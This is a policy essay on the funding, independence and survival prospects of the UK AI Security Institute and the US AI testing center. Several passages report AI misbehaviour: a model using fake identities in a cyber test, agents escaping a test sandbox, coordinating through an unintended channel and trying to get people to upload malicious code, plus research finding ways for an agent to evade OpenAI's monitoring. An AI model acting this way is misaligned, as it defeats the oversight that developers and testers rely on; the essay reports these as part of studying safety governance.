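The American record is worse so far, although it doesn't prove interference. The center has stopped publishing most of the results that would show whether it is independent, and it has lost two directors in a few months. One was dismissed without a public reason, and the other resigned after three months. Neither departure shows that anyone objected to a finding, but both make it easier to believe that a future director would avoid findings that could cause trouble.

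The publication halt began before the reported plan to move three officials, so the move cannot have caused it. White House pressure is still a possible cause, because Kratsios and Cairncross may have been involved with the center since about April.

The promised benefits have not clearly appeared either. Trump requested more money for the center before the plan to move its officials became public, and Congress has not granted it. The case for close ties to the White House would be stronger if the White House used its influence to get that money into a spending law, and stronger still if the center published a critical evaluation of an American company's model while its senior staff were working at the White House.

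For now, outsiders have more information about the British institute than about the American center. The British government announced the institute's move, named its leaders and let them answer questions in Parliament, so a committee can ask who approved or delayed a report. The US Congress would first have to find out who runs the center.

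## Dependence on AI companies for access, resources and support

Even an institute with a secure budget and no political interference would need access to frontier models before release, which only AI companies can supply. In September 2026 Anthropic kept its most powerful model from the UK institute. Lack of money was not the problem. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that Bloomberg considers the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

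Money can buy staff, computing power and the use of models that are already on sale. But ordinary customers get a model only after its release, with its safeguards on, and usually under terms that forbid attempts to extract weapons instructions. Testers need more access than that. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the US center models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets staff measure what a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block.

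A larger budget lets an institute hire more skilled testers, which gives companies more to gain from sharing their models with it. But the budget does not give the institute any right to access those models.

### What the voluntary agreements promise

Britain has published one of its agreements in full. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind agrees to give the UK institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The text does not define "priority", list any models or set a number of days for testing. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, and creates no financial commitments. It runs for 36 months, so it will lapse around the end of 2028 unless the two sides renew it.

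The same memorandum covers a possible Gemini service for government departments, a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and early use of Google's scientific tools by British researchers. Signing it gives Google no advantage in bidding for government contracts. But a minister who wants the company's help with schools and public services may be slow to criticize it publicly if it gives testers poor access.

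On the same day, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind also has a memorandum with the institute itself on basic safety and security research.

The first American agreements date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI also agreed to testing by the UK institute. Neither of NIST's announcements names Meta.

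Governments can change the terms too. The center renegotiated its older agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under the updated versions (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST has apparently not published the texts, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreements now require more or less of the companies than they did in 2024.

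Companies can withhold a good deal under any of these agreements. UK staff receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Without this information, it is harder to judge whether a model learned to behave well or only to pass tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute's assessment differs from their own.

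### When companies withheld models

The UK institute had trouble getting access to models within months of its launch. In May 2024 the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" about the institute's access to future models, Research Professional News reported. Computer Weekly linked the concern to Politico reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, although companies had agreed to this at the Bletchley summit six months earlier.

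By April 2026 the UK institute was in a much better position. Anthropic had decided its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and security experts cited them widely.

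In early September, Anthropic gave a set of American organizations access to a successor, Mythos 5.1, but did not give access to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026) says in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. OpenAI let the institute test its Astra model the same week. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

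In July the institute had found the previous model, Mythos 5, using fake identities in a cyber test. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic had neither explained why it withheld the new model from the institute nor linked the decision to that finding, so the natural suspicion that it was punishing an unwelcome result is unconfirmed.

Pressure from the US government is a more likely cause. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it was working with the government to give more partners access. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, either US agencies had already finished testing Astra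 when the institute tested it, or officials were not applying the policy evenly.

The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute could presumably still test these as a paying customer. It could not do so with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved users. If companies restrict more of their strongest models this way, the institute will not be able to make up for a refusal by testing after release.

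The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary, said that neither company had immediately commented, nor had Trump's representatives. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 for about three weeks when the Politico report appeared.

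The reversal allows companies to share models with Britain but does not require it, and the White House could make the same request again. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In practice, the UK institute needs the consent of both an American company and the American government. Some members of Parliament want a British law giving the institute a right to access models, which would remove the need for the company's consent but not the American government's.

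The order of testing also affects access. If a company releases a model as soon as the American review ends, British testers get no chance to test it before release, even though nobody has refused them access.

The US center is better placed, because its parent, the Commerce Department, enforces export controls and has already used them against Anthropic's models. No law requires companies to submit models to the center, but they have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the department.

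Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the UK institute should do more work that does not depend on early access to models. It could help set testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure, or develop ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. A company could not stop this work by withholding a model. But the institute was created mainly to warn ministers about dangerous models before their release, and this work would not do that.

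### Credits and grants from outside

Companies and other donors also contribute to government work on AI safety. The largest contribution is for the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, not the institute. The institute's own grant fund, the Alignment Project, has several outside backers.

| Donor | Recipient | Contribution | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200m in model credits | One figure for both, no expiry date given |
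| Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research | AI Biosecurity Lab | Partnerships of no stated value | Not stated |
| Amazon Web Services | Alignment Project | Up to £5m in cloud computing credits | For researchers who win grants |
| OpenAI | Alignment Project | £5.6m, added in February 2026 | No influence on the choice of projects, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others | Alignment Project | Support of no stated value | Not stated |

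The model credits are worth up to £200 million, twice what HM Treasury is giving the lab. A credit is prepaid use of a company's models, normally valued at the price customers pay, so the gift probably costs the companies less than its stated value. The lab can spend the credits only on the donors' models, not on scientists or equipment. The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, as it does in the US center's appropriation.

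Losing the credits would not directly affect the institute. But a minister deciding how hard to press Anthropic over a withheld model would know that the company also supports one of the government's most prominent AI projects.

OpenAI's grant makes up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the projects that had already passed the fund's selection process. That protects the choice of projects in a given round from OpenAI's influence, but the company can decline to contribute to the next one. The project pays outside researchers, so if OpenAI withdrew, the project would award fewer grants, but this would not shut down the institute's testing.

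### Pay and hiring

The UK institute pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The Star.

The institute reaches even that level of pay only by adding a large allowance to normal civil service salaries. In an advertisement on Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* page, the most senior level had a base salary of £68,770 and a technical allowance of £76,230, while the lowest had a base salary of £35,720 and an allowance of at least £29,280. The government adds a pension contribution of nearly 29%, but only on the base salary.

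If ministers abolished the allowance, a senior researcher would lose more than half their pay. Ministers could also freeze it for new staff, which would damage recruitment without closing a post or changing the institute's published budget. Promotion offers little extra money. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advertisement offered between £100,000 and £162,500, so the director's maximum was £17,500 above a top researcher's.

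British departments must normally choose civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, which can take months. In 2024 the British institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, for help. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the people the institute wanted as among the most heavily recruited in their fields. The commission can allow exceptions to open competition, including for temporary appointments. The institute also takes staff on secondment from other employers.

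Most US federal employees cannot earn more than a little under $200,000, almost the same as the British maximum. In December 2023 the federal personnel office let agencies hire AI specialists faster by skipping the usual rating and ranking of applicants. Agencies can also borrow experts from universities and nonprofits, normally for up to two years with a possible two-year extension.

New federal employees usually serve a probationary period with few protections against dismissal. This is why the dismissals NIST was preparing in early 2025 were such a threat to the institute.

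Some turnover is useful because people who have recently left a company know how it currently builds models. The New York Times article describes work at the UK institute as a government "tour of duty". The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, is led by Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who chose it over a job in San Francisco. His team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

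Experienced testers have skills that are hard to write down, such as knowing which attacks tend to work, when a failed attack is worth repeating and whom to call at the company. If several testers leave at once, the remaining staff have to spend their time recruiting and training, and a test may miss a model's dangerous ability because nobody tried hard enough to find it. Companies would then have less reason to share models with the institute, even though it would still have its budget and agreements.

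People who move between companies and government also have conflicts of interest. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass it. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed likely to reach $900 billion. Few candidates would probably give up that much, but an institute that let staff keep such investments would struggle to defend its results.

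### Why companies want a better-funded US center

OpenAI lobbied for more money for the US center, according to ABC News, even though the center looks for faults in its products. There are two plausible explanations.

AI companies give the institutes access partly because they want competent testing. The institutes find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed, and they do it for free. Davies says companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private company can't obtain. And if a rival's model caused a disaster, the whole industry would probably suffer, so each company benefits when someone tests its rivals' models.

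The other explanation is that companies would rather have a friendly tester than a regulator. The center can't fine them or stop a release, and one of its official tasks is to resist foreign rules that burden them. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. A larger center could do the checking, which would make the pact more credible without giving anyone the power to enforce it.

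A company could easily want both competent testing and to avoid regulation, and either motive would explain lobbying for a bigger institute budget. Its motives are easier to judge from whether it also supports measures that could hurt it, such as a legal duty to submit models or the publication of unfavorable results. A company that wanted only competent testing would have little reason to oppose these measures, while one that wanted to avoid regulation would probably support the budget and oppose the legal duty.

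So far the lobbying has had little visible effect, since the center's funding is still capped at $10 million. Company support may also be less reliable than it looks. OpenAI gives up almost nothing by supporting the center while it is small and its agreements are voluntary, and the company could withdraw its support after one damaging report.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let private evaluators work inside their organizations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights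 to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works on subjects it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators may learn things that government testers don't, because they can watch how a company uses its models internally. METR had already shown the value of such access. In a report published in October, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, described spending three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, which OpenAI has since extended.

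If public funding fell, private evaluators could take over much of the technical testing for companies that give them access, and could also keep the public informed. The US center has stopped publishing most of its results, so METR's reports may already be the better source on some American models.

Other parts of an institute's work would be much harder to replace. Private evaluators do not normally have access to secret intelligence about weapons programs, and they have no official duty to warn ministers. They can't represent a country in negotiations or answer to its legislature. A team of six people at one company is also much smaller than the UK institute's technical staff.

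A bank can't send its examiner away, because the law gives the regulator a right to be there. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves this out. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, set the terms and can presumably end the arrangements. A company with something to hide can also choose not to invite evaluators.

Private evaluators could hire some of the specialists who leave a shrinking institute, and may be able to offer them higher salaries. But these evaluators also benefit from public spending. Several use the UK institute's Inspect software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo Research among the organizations that have grown up around the institute. A government that cut its institute and relied on private testers might therefore weaken them too, and their tests would be limited to the questions AI companies had agreed to let them investigate.

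## Why new public bodies are easy to reverse

The case for expecting new public bodies like the AI safety institutes to lose their funding starts from how they began and who benefits from them:

1. One office created the body, so one office can remake or close it.
2. Its benefits reach everyone in tiny amounts, and its successes are harms that never happen, which nobody sees.
3. It therefore has few organized defenders, while the people who bear its costs are few and can organize easily.
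4. Its support depends on current public attention and on the politicians who happen to be in office.
5. Attention fades and politicians leave, so its funding is likely to be reversed.

The fifth statement doesn't follow from the first four. A body that is easy to close can stay open for decades if nobody with the power to close it wants to. The argument therefore needs evidence that new governments do act against the bodies they inherit.

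### Who gains and who pays

The institutes' benefits are spread thinly across the public. If the UK institute's tests prevent a serious cyberattack, tens of millions of people become slightly safer without knowing which attack they avoided. Although the institute can show that a model is dangerous, as it did with Mythos in April 2026, it can't show what would have happened without the warning.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. For example, a factory owner facing an expensive safety rule will hire a lobbyist, while the neighbors who would breathe cleaner air mostly won't.

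But the costs of the institutes are also small for each person. The UK institute's planned £60 million comes to about 87 pence a year for each resident, and the US center's $10 million to about 3 cents, which is too little for any taxpayer to campaign to get back.

AI companies have far more at stake, and they are well organized. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. Their combined $48.5 million is almost five times the center's yearly ceiling, although the companies also lobby on many other subjects.

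So far, some AI companies have used their influence to support the center. They risk little by doing so, because the center can't fine them or block a release. The claim about concentrated opponents fits a regulator much better than a voluntary tester, but it could become true of either institute if a law gave that institute powers over companies.

The institutes have concentrated rivals in the other programs funded from the same budgets. A university or a NIST laboratory that wants more money only has to persuade the same officials that its own work matters more, and it can do this without criticizing an AI institute.

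### How long American agencies last

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by checking how many of 175 organizations that existed within the US executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. Only 27 (15%) had disappeared, or about 0.3% a year.

Kaufman's method could not detect an agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Those short-lived agencies matter most for judging whether a body founded three years ago will survive.

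In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, so about 3.8% of agencies ended in an average year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

Many of these endings were reorganizations. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency.

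Lewis then used a survival model, a statistical method that estimates how much each condition raises or lowers an agency's yearly risk of ending.

| Condition | Effect on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| The president's party differs from that of the president when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | About double |
| One party's full control has given way to the other's | 236% higher |
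| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
| A statute created the agency | About half |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear effect |

These results support the claim that an agency's origin affects its survival. Agencies created by executive action, as the US center was, were about twice as likely to end as those created by statute. However, the statute may account for only part of the difference, because a proposal that can pass Congress usually has broad support already, and that support might protect the agency even without the law.

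The center also faced two of the other risks in 2025, when a president from the opposing party took office with his own party in control of Congress. Multiplying their effects gives a risk a little more than three times as high. As a rough illustration, tripling the average risk would bring it to about 12% a year, which would still leave an agency with a 77% chance of lasting two years. The center's survival is therefore only weak evidence against the argument. Its risk should fall in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress.

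The comparison is loose because Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, so the center might not have qualified for his list.

### How long British agencies last

British governments face fewer obstacles than American ones to closing the public bodies they inherit. Two studies suggest that the individual minister matters more than the party in power to whether a body is closed.

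*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, uses survival models to study Britain's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. An executive agency, such as the one that issues driving licenses, is a unit of a department with its own chief executive and performance targets. The paper finds that ministers tried to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that received a lot of media attention.

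Agencies that missed their targets did not appear more likely to close than those that met them, and replacement agencies did no better than the ones that had closed. Agencies that depended less on government appropriations were somewhat less likely to close.

This study gives reason to reconsider two steps in the argument. Public attention, which the argument counts as protection, also makes a body a more tempting target for a new minister. And it may matter less than it seems that an institute's successes are hard to see, because agencies whose performance the government measured against targets every year got no apparent protection from doing well. Those targets may have been poor measures of an agency's value, though, and neither AI institute is an executive agency.

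Executive agencies also went out of fashion as a group. Talbot and Talbot report in *One step forward, two steps back?* that the share of civil servants working in these agencies fell from nearly eight in ten to fewer than one in four.

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Bodies that were both created and closed in this period lasted a median of 10 years. Right-wing governments and heavily indebted governments closed more bodies. But a change in the governing party's position made no difference to the risk of closure, which surprised the researchers because single-party governments in Britain can close bodies so easily.

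Regulators lasted longer than other public bodies in the data. One explanation is that closing a body can damage a government's reputation. A company that builds a water main needs to trust that the rules on prices will last, and it will invest less if ministers abolish the regulator whenever they like. The UK institute has less of this protection because no investor relies on its decisions, although AI companies and allied governments may rely on its discretion.

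Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'* reports Institute for Government research which found that the number of advisory public bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 about twelve years later. The think tank said that ministers often closed bodies without understanding what they did, and gave as examples Public Health England and the Audit Commission, which checked the accounts of local public bodies.

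### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had stronger formal protections than either AI institute. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to give members their own advice on new technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers in 23 years.

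A growing budget is weak evidence that an agency is safe if the people who control its money are about to be replaced. Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment $2 million in fiscal 1974 and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, its largest budget before adjusting for inflation. Fiscal 1995 was also its last full year of funding.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007), committee chairmen announced that they would close the Office of Technology Assessment by leaving its money out of the next spending bill. This saved about $1 of every $70,000 the federal government spent that year. But it let Congress point to a cut in its own budget, and a small agency with few voters behind it was easy to cut.

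Critics had complained for years that the office's studies took too long, often 18 months or more, and repeated work that other agencies could do. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, particularly after it cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The office worked mainly for committee chairs, and Democrats had controlled the House since the office was created, so many of the members who took charge in 1995 had little reason to feel that it worked for them.

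Few of them argued that its work was poor. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, told members, "I admit OTA has done a good job." He wanted the Congressional Research Service and the audit office, GAO, to take over its essential work.

The Office of Technology Assessment had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service and cutting the office's budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee replied that such a merger would harm the research service. The final law left out the transfer and provided $3.6 million to wind the office down. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication *The OTA Legacy*.

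Congress never repealed the 1972 act. It still describes the office's duties, its board and its director's term of up to six years, although the office has had no staff for three decades. To reopen the office, Congress would only have to appropriate money and appoint a board.

Lawmakers have introduced bills to fund the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in nearly every Congress since 2001, according to CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from a group that wants the office back. In 2010 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, asked for $2.5 million to restart it and expected the budget to grow to about $35 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010). The closest attempt came in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for the office, but the final act left the money out.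 In May 2025, 34 representatives asked for $6 million again, Duffany (2025) reports in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*.

The latest attempt, which began in late October 2026, would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Its sponsors, named in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), include Jay Obernolte, who is also trying to write the US center into law.

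The office has stayed closed partly because of how appropriations work. Unless Congress agrees on a sum, an agency gets nothing. That default helped opponents close the office in 1995 and has made it harder to reopen since. An institute that lost its funding for a year might therefore be gone for much longer, even if most legislators later regretted the decision.

Lack of demand from Congress may be another reason. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that Congress could fund expert offices at any level it liked but did not seem to want to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) says a new office would need members of Congress to bring it questions early and keep coming back.

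GAO later took on some of the work. Congress paid for a trial technology assessment there in fiscal 2002, seven years after the closure, and GAO opened a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar called it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. GAO's funding isn't secure either, since the House Appropriations Committee voted in June 2025 to cut it by 49%, according to CSRL's *OTA* page.

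The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a founding statute, a balanced board and a long record, but it still closed when its opponents took control of its budget. This weakens the claim that a statute is the main thing new bodies lack. Unlike the AI institutes, however, the OTA served only Congress, so the politicians who closed it were also its only users. A president or prime minister who uses an institute's tests would lose something by closing it.

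### What happened to the two institutes

New governments have kept the institutes open so far. The UK institute has remained open through two changes of prime minister, one of which brought a new party to power, and its funding has increased. The US center is still open even though a returning president revoked the order behind it on his first day back in office, and its funding ceiling has stayed the same.

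Neither institute has depended on its founder staying in office. Rishi Sunak left office eight months after the UK institute opened, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who set up the American one, left after 14 months. Their successors kept both institutes despite having no personal stake in them. Because the institutes depend on whoever is in office, each change of government puts them at risk but may also bring a new supporter.

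The argument predicts smaller changes much better than it predicts closure. Both institutes have changed their names and missions. The center lost two directors within a few months in 2026, and the UK institute got a new parent department.

These changes resemble what James and colleagues found in older British agencies, where new ministers wanted to make their mark. Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute after seven months in office, and Howard Lutnick renamed the American one after less than four. Renaming an institute lets a minister claim it as his own while keeping its specialists and its agreements with companies, which would take years to rebuild.

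*Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* follows every agency in the Swedish central administration from 1960 to 2014. It argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo protections their predecessors built into them.

Whether the institutes have survived depends partly on the definition of survival. The US center has survived by Lewis's rule, because its name and functions changed but it is still part of NIST. Greasley and Hanretty argue that even a new name can break an agency's continuity, since outsiders have to learn again what to expect from it. By that reasoning, the center ended when Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and again when it became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. The UK institute has come close to ending by Lewis's rule, because its name, its department and part of its work have changed since February 2025. Its staff kept testing models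 throughout.

The first four statements of the argument therefore show that a few officials can remake an institute quickly, and the record shows that officials do. They don't show that the institute will lose its funding, though that is the conclusion usually drawn from them. Having so few decision-makers makes funding easy to cut, but it also made it easy for Britain to add £120 million in a single Budget.

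### Whether the summer's incidents raised British funding

That increase came soon after several alarming incidents with AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Narayan described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September 2026. One agent used a previously unknown security flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel that nobody had meant to give them. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

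All of this happened during testing or development, and Narayan said that ordinary security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented it. One of the incidents involved the UK institute's own agents, which it had deliberately given internet access. When the institute discovered what they had done, it stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

The government announced the extra money less than seven weeks after Narayan's statement. In the government statement quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, it mentioned cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats" but did not refer to the incidents. The newspaper made the link itself by reporting the funding and Narayan's statement together, though the timing also suggests a connection.

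In his statement, Narayan listed money the government had already committed, including £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents with AI agents, but he announced nothing new for the institute. If ministers had already decided to expand the institute in response to the incidents, this was an obvious time to say so. However, ministers usually save new spending for the Budget, which was only weeks away.

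Ministers had other reasons to spend more. The institute had reported in May that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Burnham, who had a strong interest in AI, became Prime Minister in July. Because the Budget normally comes once a year, anything that persuaded ministers during 2026 was likely to show up in October's, so the order of events doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

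The incidents involved models from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and American politicians could read the same reports as their British counterparts. Yet by early December Congress had not raised the center's funding. The President had made the $27 million request for 2027 in his regular budget, months before the summer. Public alarm was evidently not enough by itself. Britain's Chancellor was about to present a Budget and could act within weeks, whereas Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills.

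The incidents probably made the British increase larger or easier to justify, but they may not have been the main cause. The institute's funding bid would help settle this. If its department had asked for about £120 million in the spring, the incidents did little more than help the request succeed. If the figure first appeared in September, they were probably decisive.

### When attention fades

The October 2025 plan is the best guide to the institute's budget in the absence of public alarm, because it predates the agent incidents and Mythos. The budget would probably return to roughly the £60 million a year in that plan, and ministers could let this happen without announcing a cut.

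This can happen to a body created in response to public alarm, as it did to Britain's Food Standards Agency. According to Greasley and Hanretty, a decade of food scares, including salmonella in eggs and mad cow disease, destroyed public trust in the farm ministry, which both promoted farming and policed food safety. Labour promised an independent agency, passed a law to create it in 1999 and opened it in 2000.

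After the 2010 election, the new government reportedly considered abolishing the agency. It kept the agency but moved responsibility for food labeling and for checking that food matched its description back to ministers' departments. In 2013, inspectors found horse meat in products sold as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to these changes.

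The food agency lost functions when people no longer worried much about food safety, and most people noticed the value of those functions only after something went wrong. The UK institute could lose work on slower or less visible dangers in the same way, and it isn't backed by a statute like the food agency's.

Attention to AI may not fade as attention to food did. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow eightfold between September 2026 and the end of 2027. More capable agents will probably cause more incidents, and each incident will give ministers another reason to pay for testing.

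More incidents would not necessarily help the institute. If one of its own tests did serious damage, a minister could give the work to the National Cyber Security Centre, which already advises on securing agents, or to the new agentic security unit. James and colleagues' findings suggest that heavy news coverage would make this more tempting for a new minister.

Next year's spending review will be a better test of British support than the October Budget was. If there has been no major incident for several months and ministers still extend the increase beyond its first few years, their support will be more than a reaction to the summer of 2026.

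## Whether these institutes should be made harder to change

An institute's supporters have a reason to want protection that would outlast public alarm, since support may fade along with it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends that Congress permanently authorize the American institute and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, proposed a British statute that would give the UK institute "operational freedom and limited political control". Opponents of such laws include people who think the institutes do the wrong work, and admirers who fear that a law would slow the institutes down.

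### The case for durability

A minister can close an institute in weeks, but a successor might need years to rebuild it. Closing one by mistake could therefore do far more harm than closing one too late.

Keeping the UK institute open for one unnecessary year costs about £60 million. That year is worth paying for if closing the institute would raise the chance of a £5 billion cyberattack by at least 1.2 percentage points. The £5 billion figure is hypothetical, and a skeptic could reply that testing doesn't prevent attacks at all. The case for making institutes harder to change therefore depends on whether their tests do any good and how long an institute takes to rebuild.

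There is good evidence that trust takes years to build. In May 2024 the UK institute was struggling to get access to models, and it was almost two years before Anthropic gave it access to one that was too dangerous for public release. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, describes a similar pattern inside government. When staff used their operating freedom to produce results, officials tended to give them more of it.

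An institute may be able to hire skilled staff faster than it can obtain equipment. Paul Christiano joined the American institute in April 2024 to lead its technical work, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it that August. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, highly secure computing has long lead times, so a government has to start building it before it needs full capacity.

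Some specialists will join a body that might be shut down. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the UK institute in October 2023, before it had formally opened, and took a big pay cut, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. She said she wanted a public body that represented people to make decisions about the technology, instead of the AI developers.

Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher on loan to the American institute, left three days before President Trump's second inauguration. Reich (2025) says in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that he left partly because of uncertainty and partly to finish other projects during his sabbatical. But he also said that, to the best of his knowledge, the vast majority of staff hired under President Biden were still there in March 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's AI order.

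These people all chose to join. Nobody has counted the candidates who looked at an institute's prospects and stayed at their companies. Still, many specialists may not need a permanent employer. The Civil Service Commission describes its exceptions to normal hiring rules as a way to bring in rare skills for a fixed period. Someone on a two-year contract mainly needs to know that the institute will last that long.

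Irving's account also supports the claim that some research takes time to prove useful. When the institute began studying AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries to misbehave, no developer had such defenses in place, so staff simulated them in games between a defending team and an attacking team. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this kind. An official looking for savings in the first year could have dismissed the work because the defenses it studied didn't exist yet.

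Alignment research, which the institute's Alignment Project funds, is even harder to justify year by year. Irving says researchers have no single approach that is very likely to work, so someone has to fund several and expect most to fail. But the control research succeeded at an institute with no legal protection. That research needed ministers to keep funding it, which a statute alone would not have guaranteed.

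There is less evidence that testers who fear for their budget soften their findings. No public case shows either institute changing a result to protect its funding. But staff who need ministers' backing have a reason not to annoy them. In its *Strategy Lead* advertisement, the AI Security Institute sought someone to "help ensure AISI has the political backing to do its most important work".

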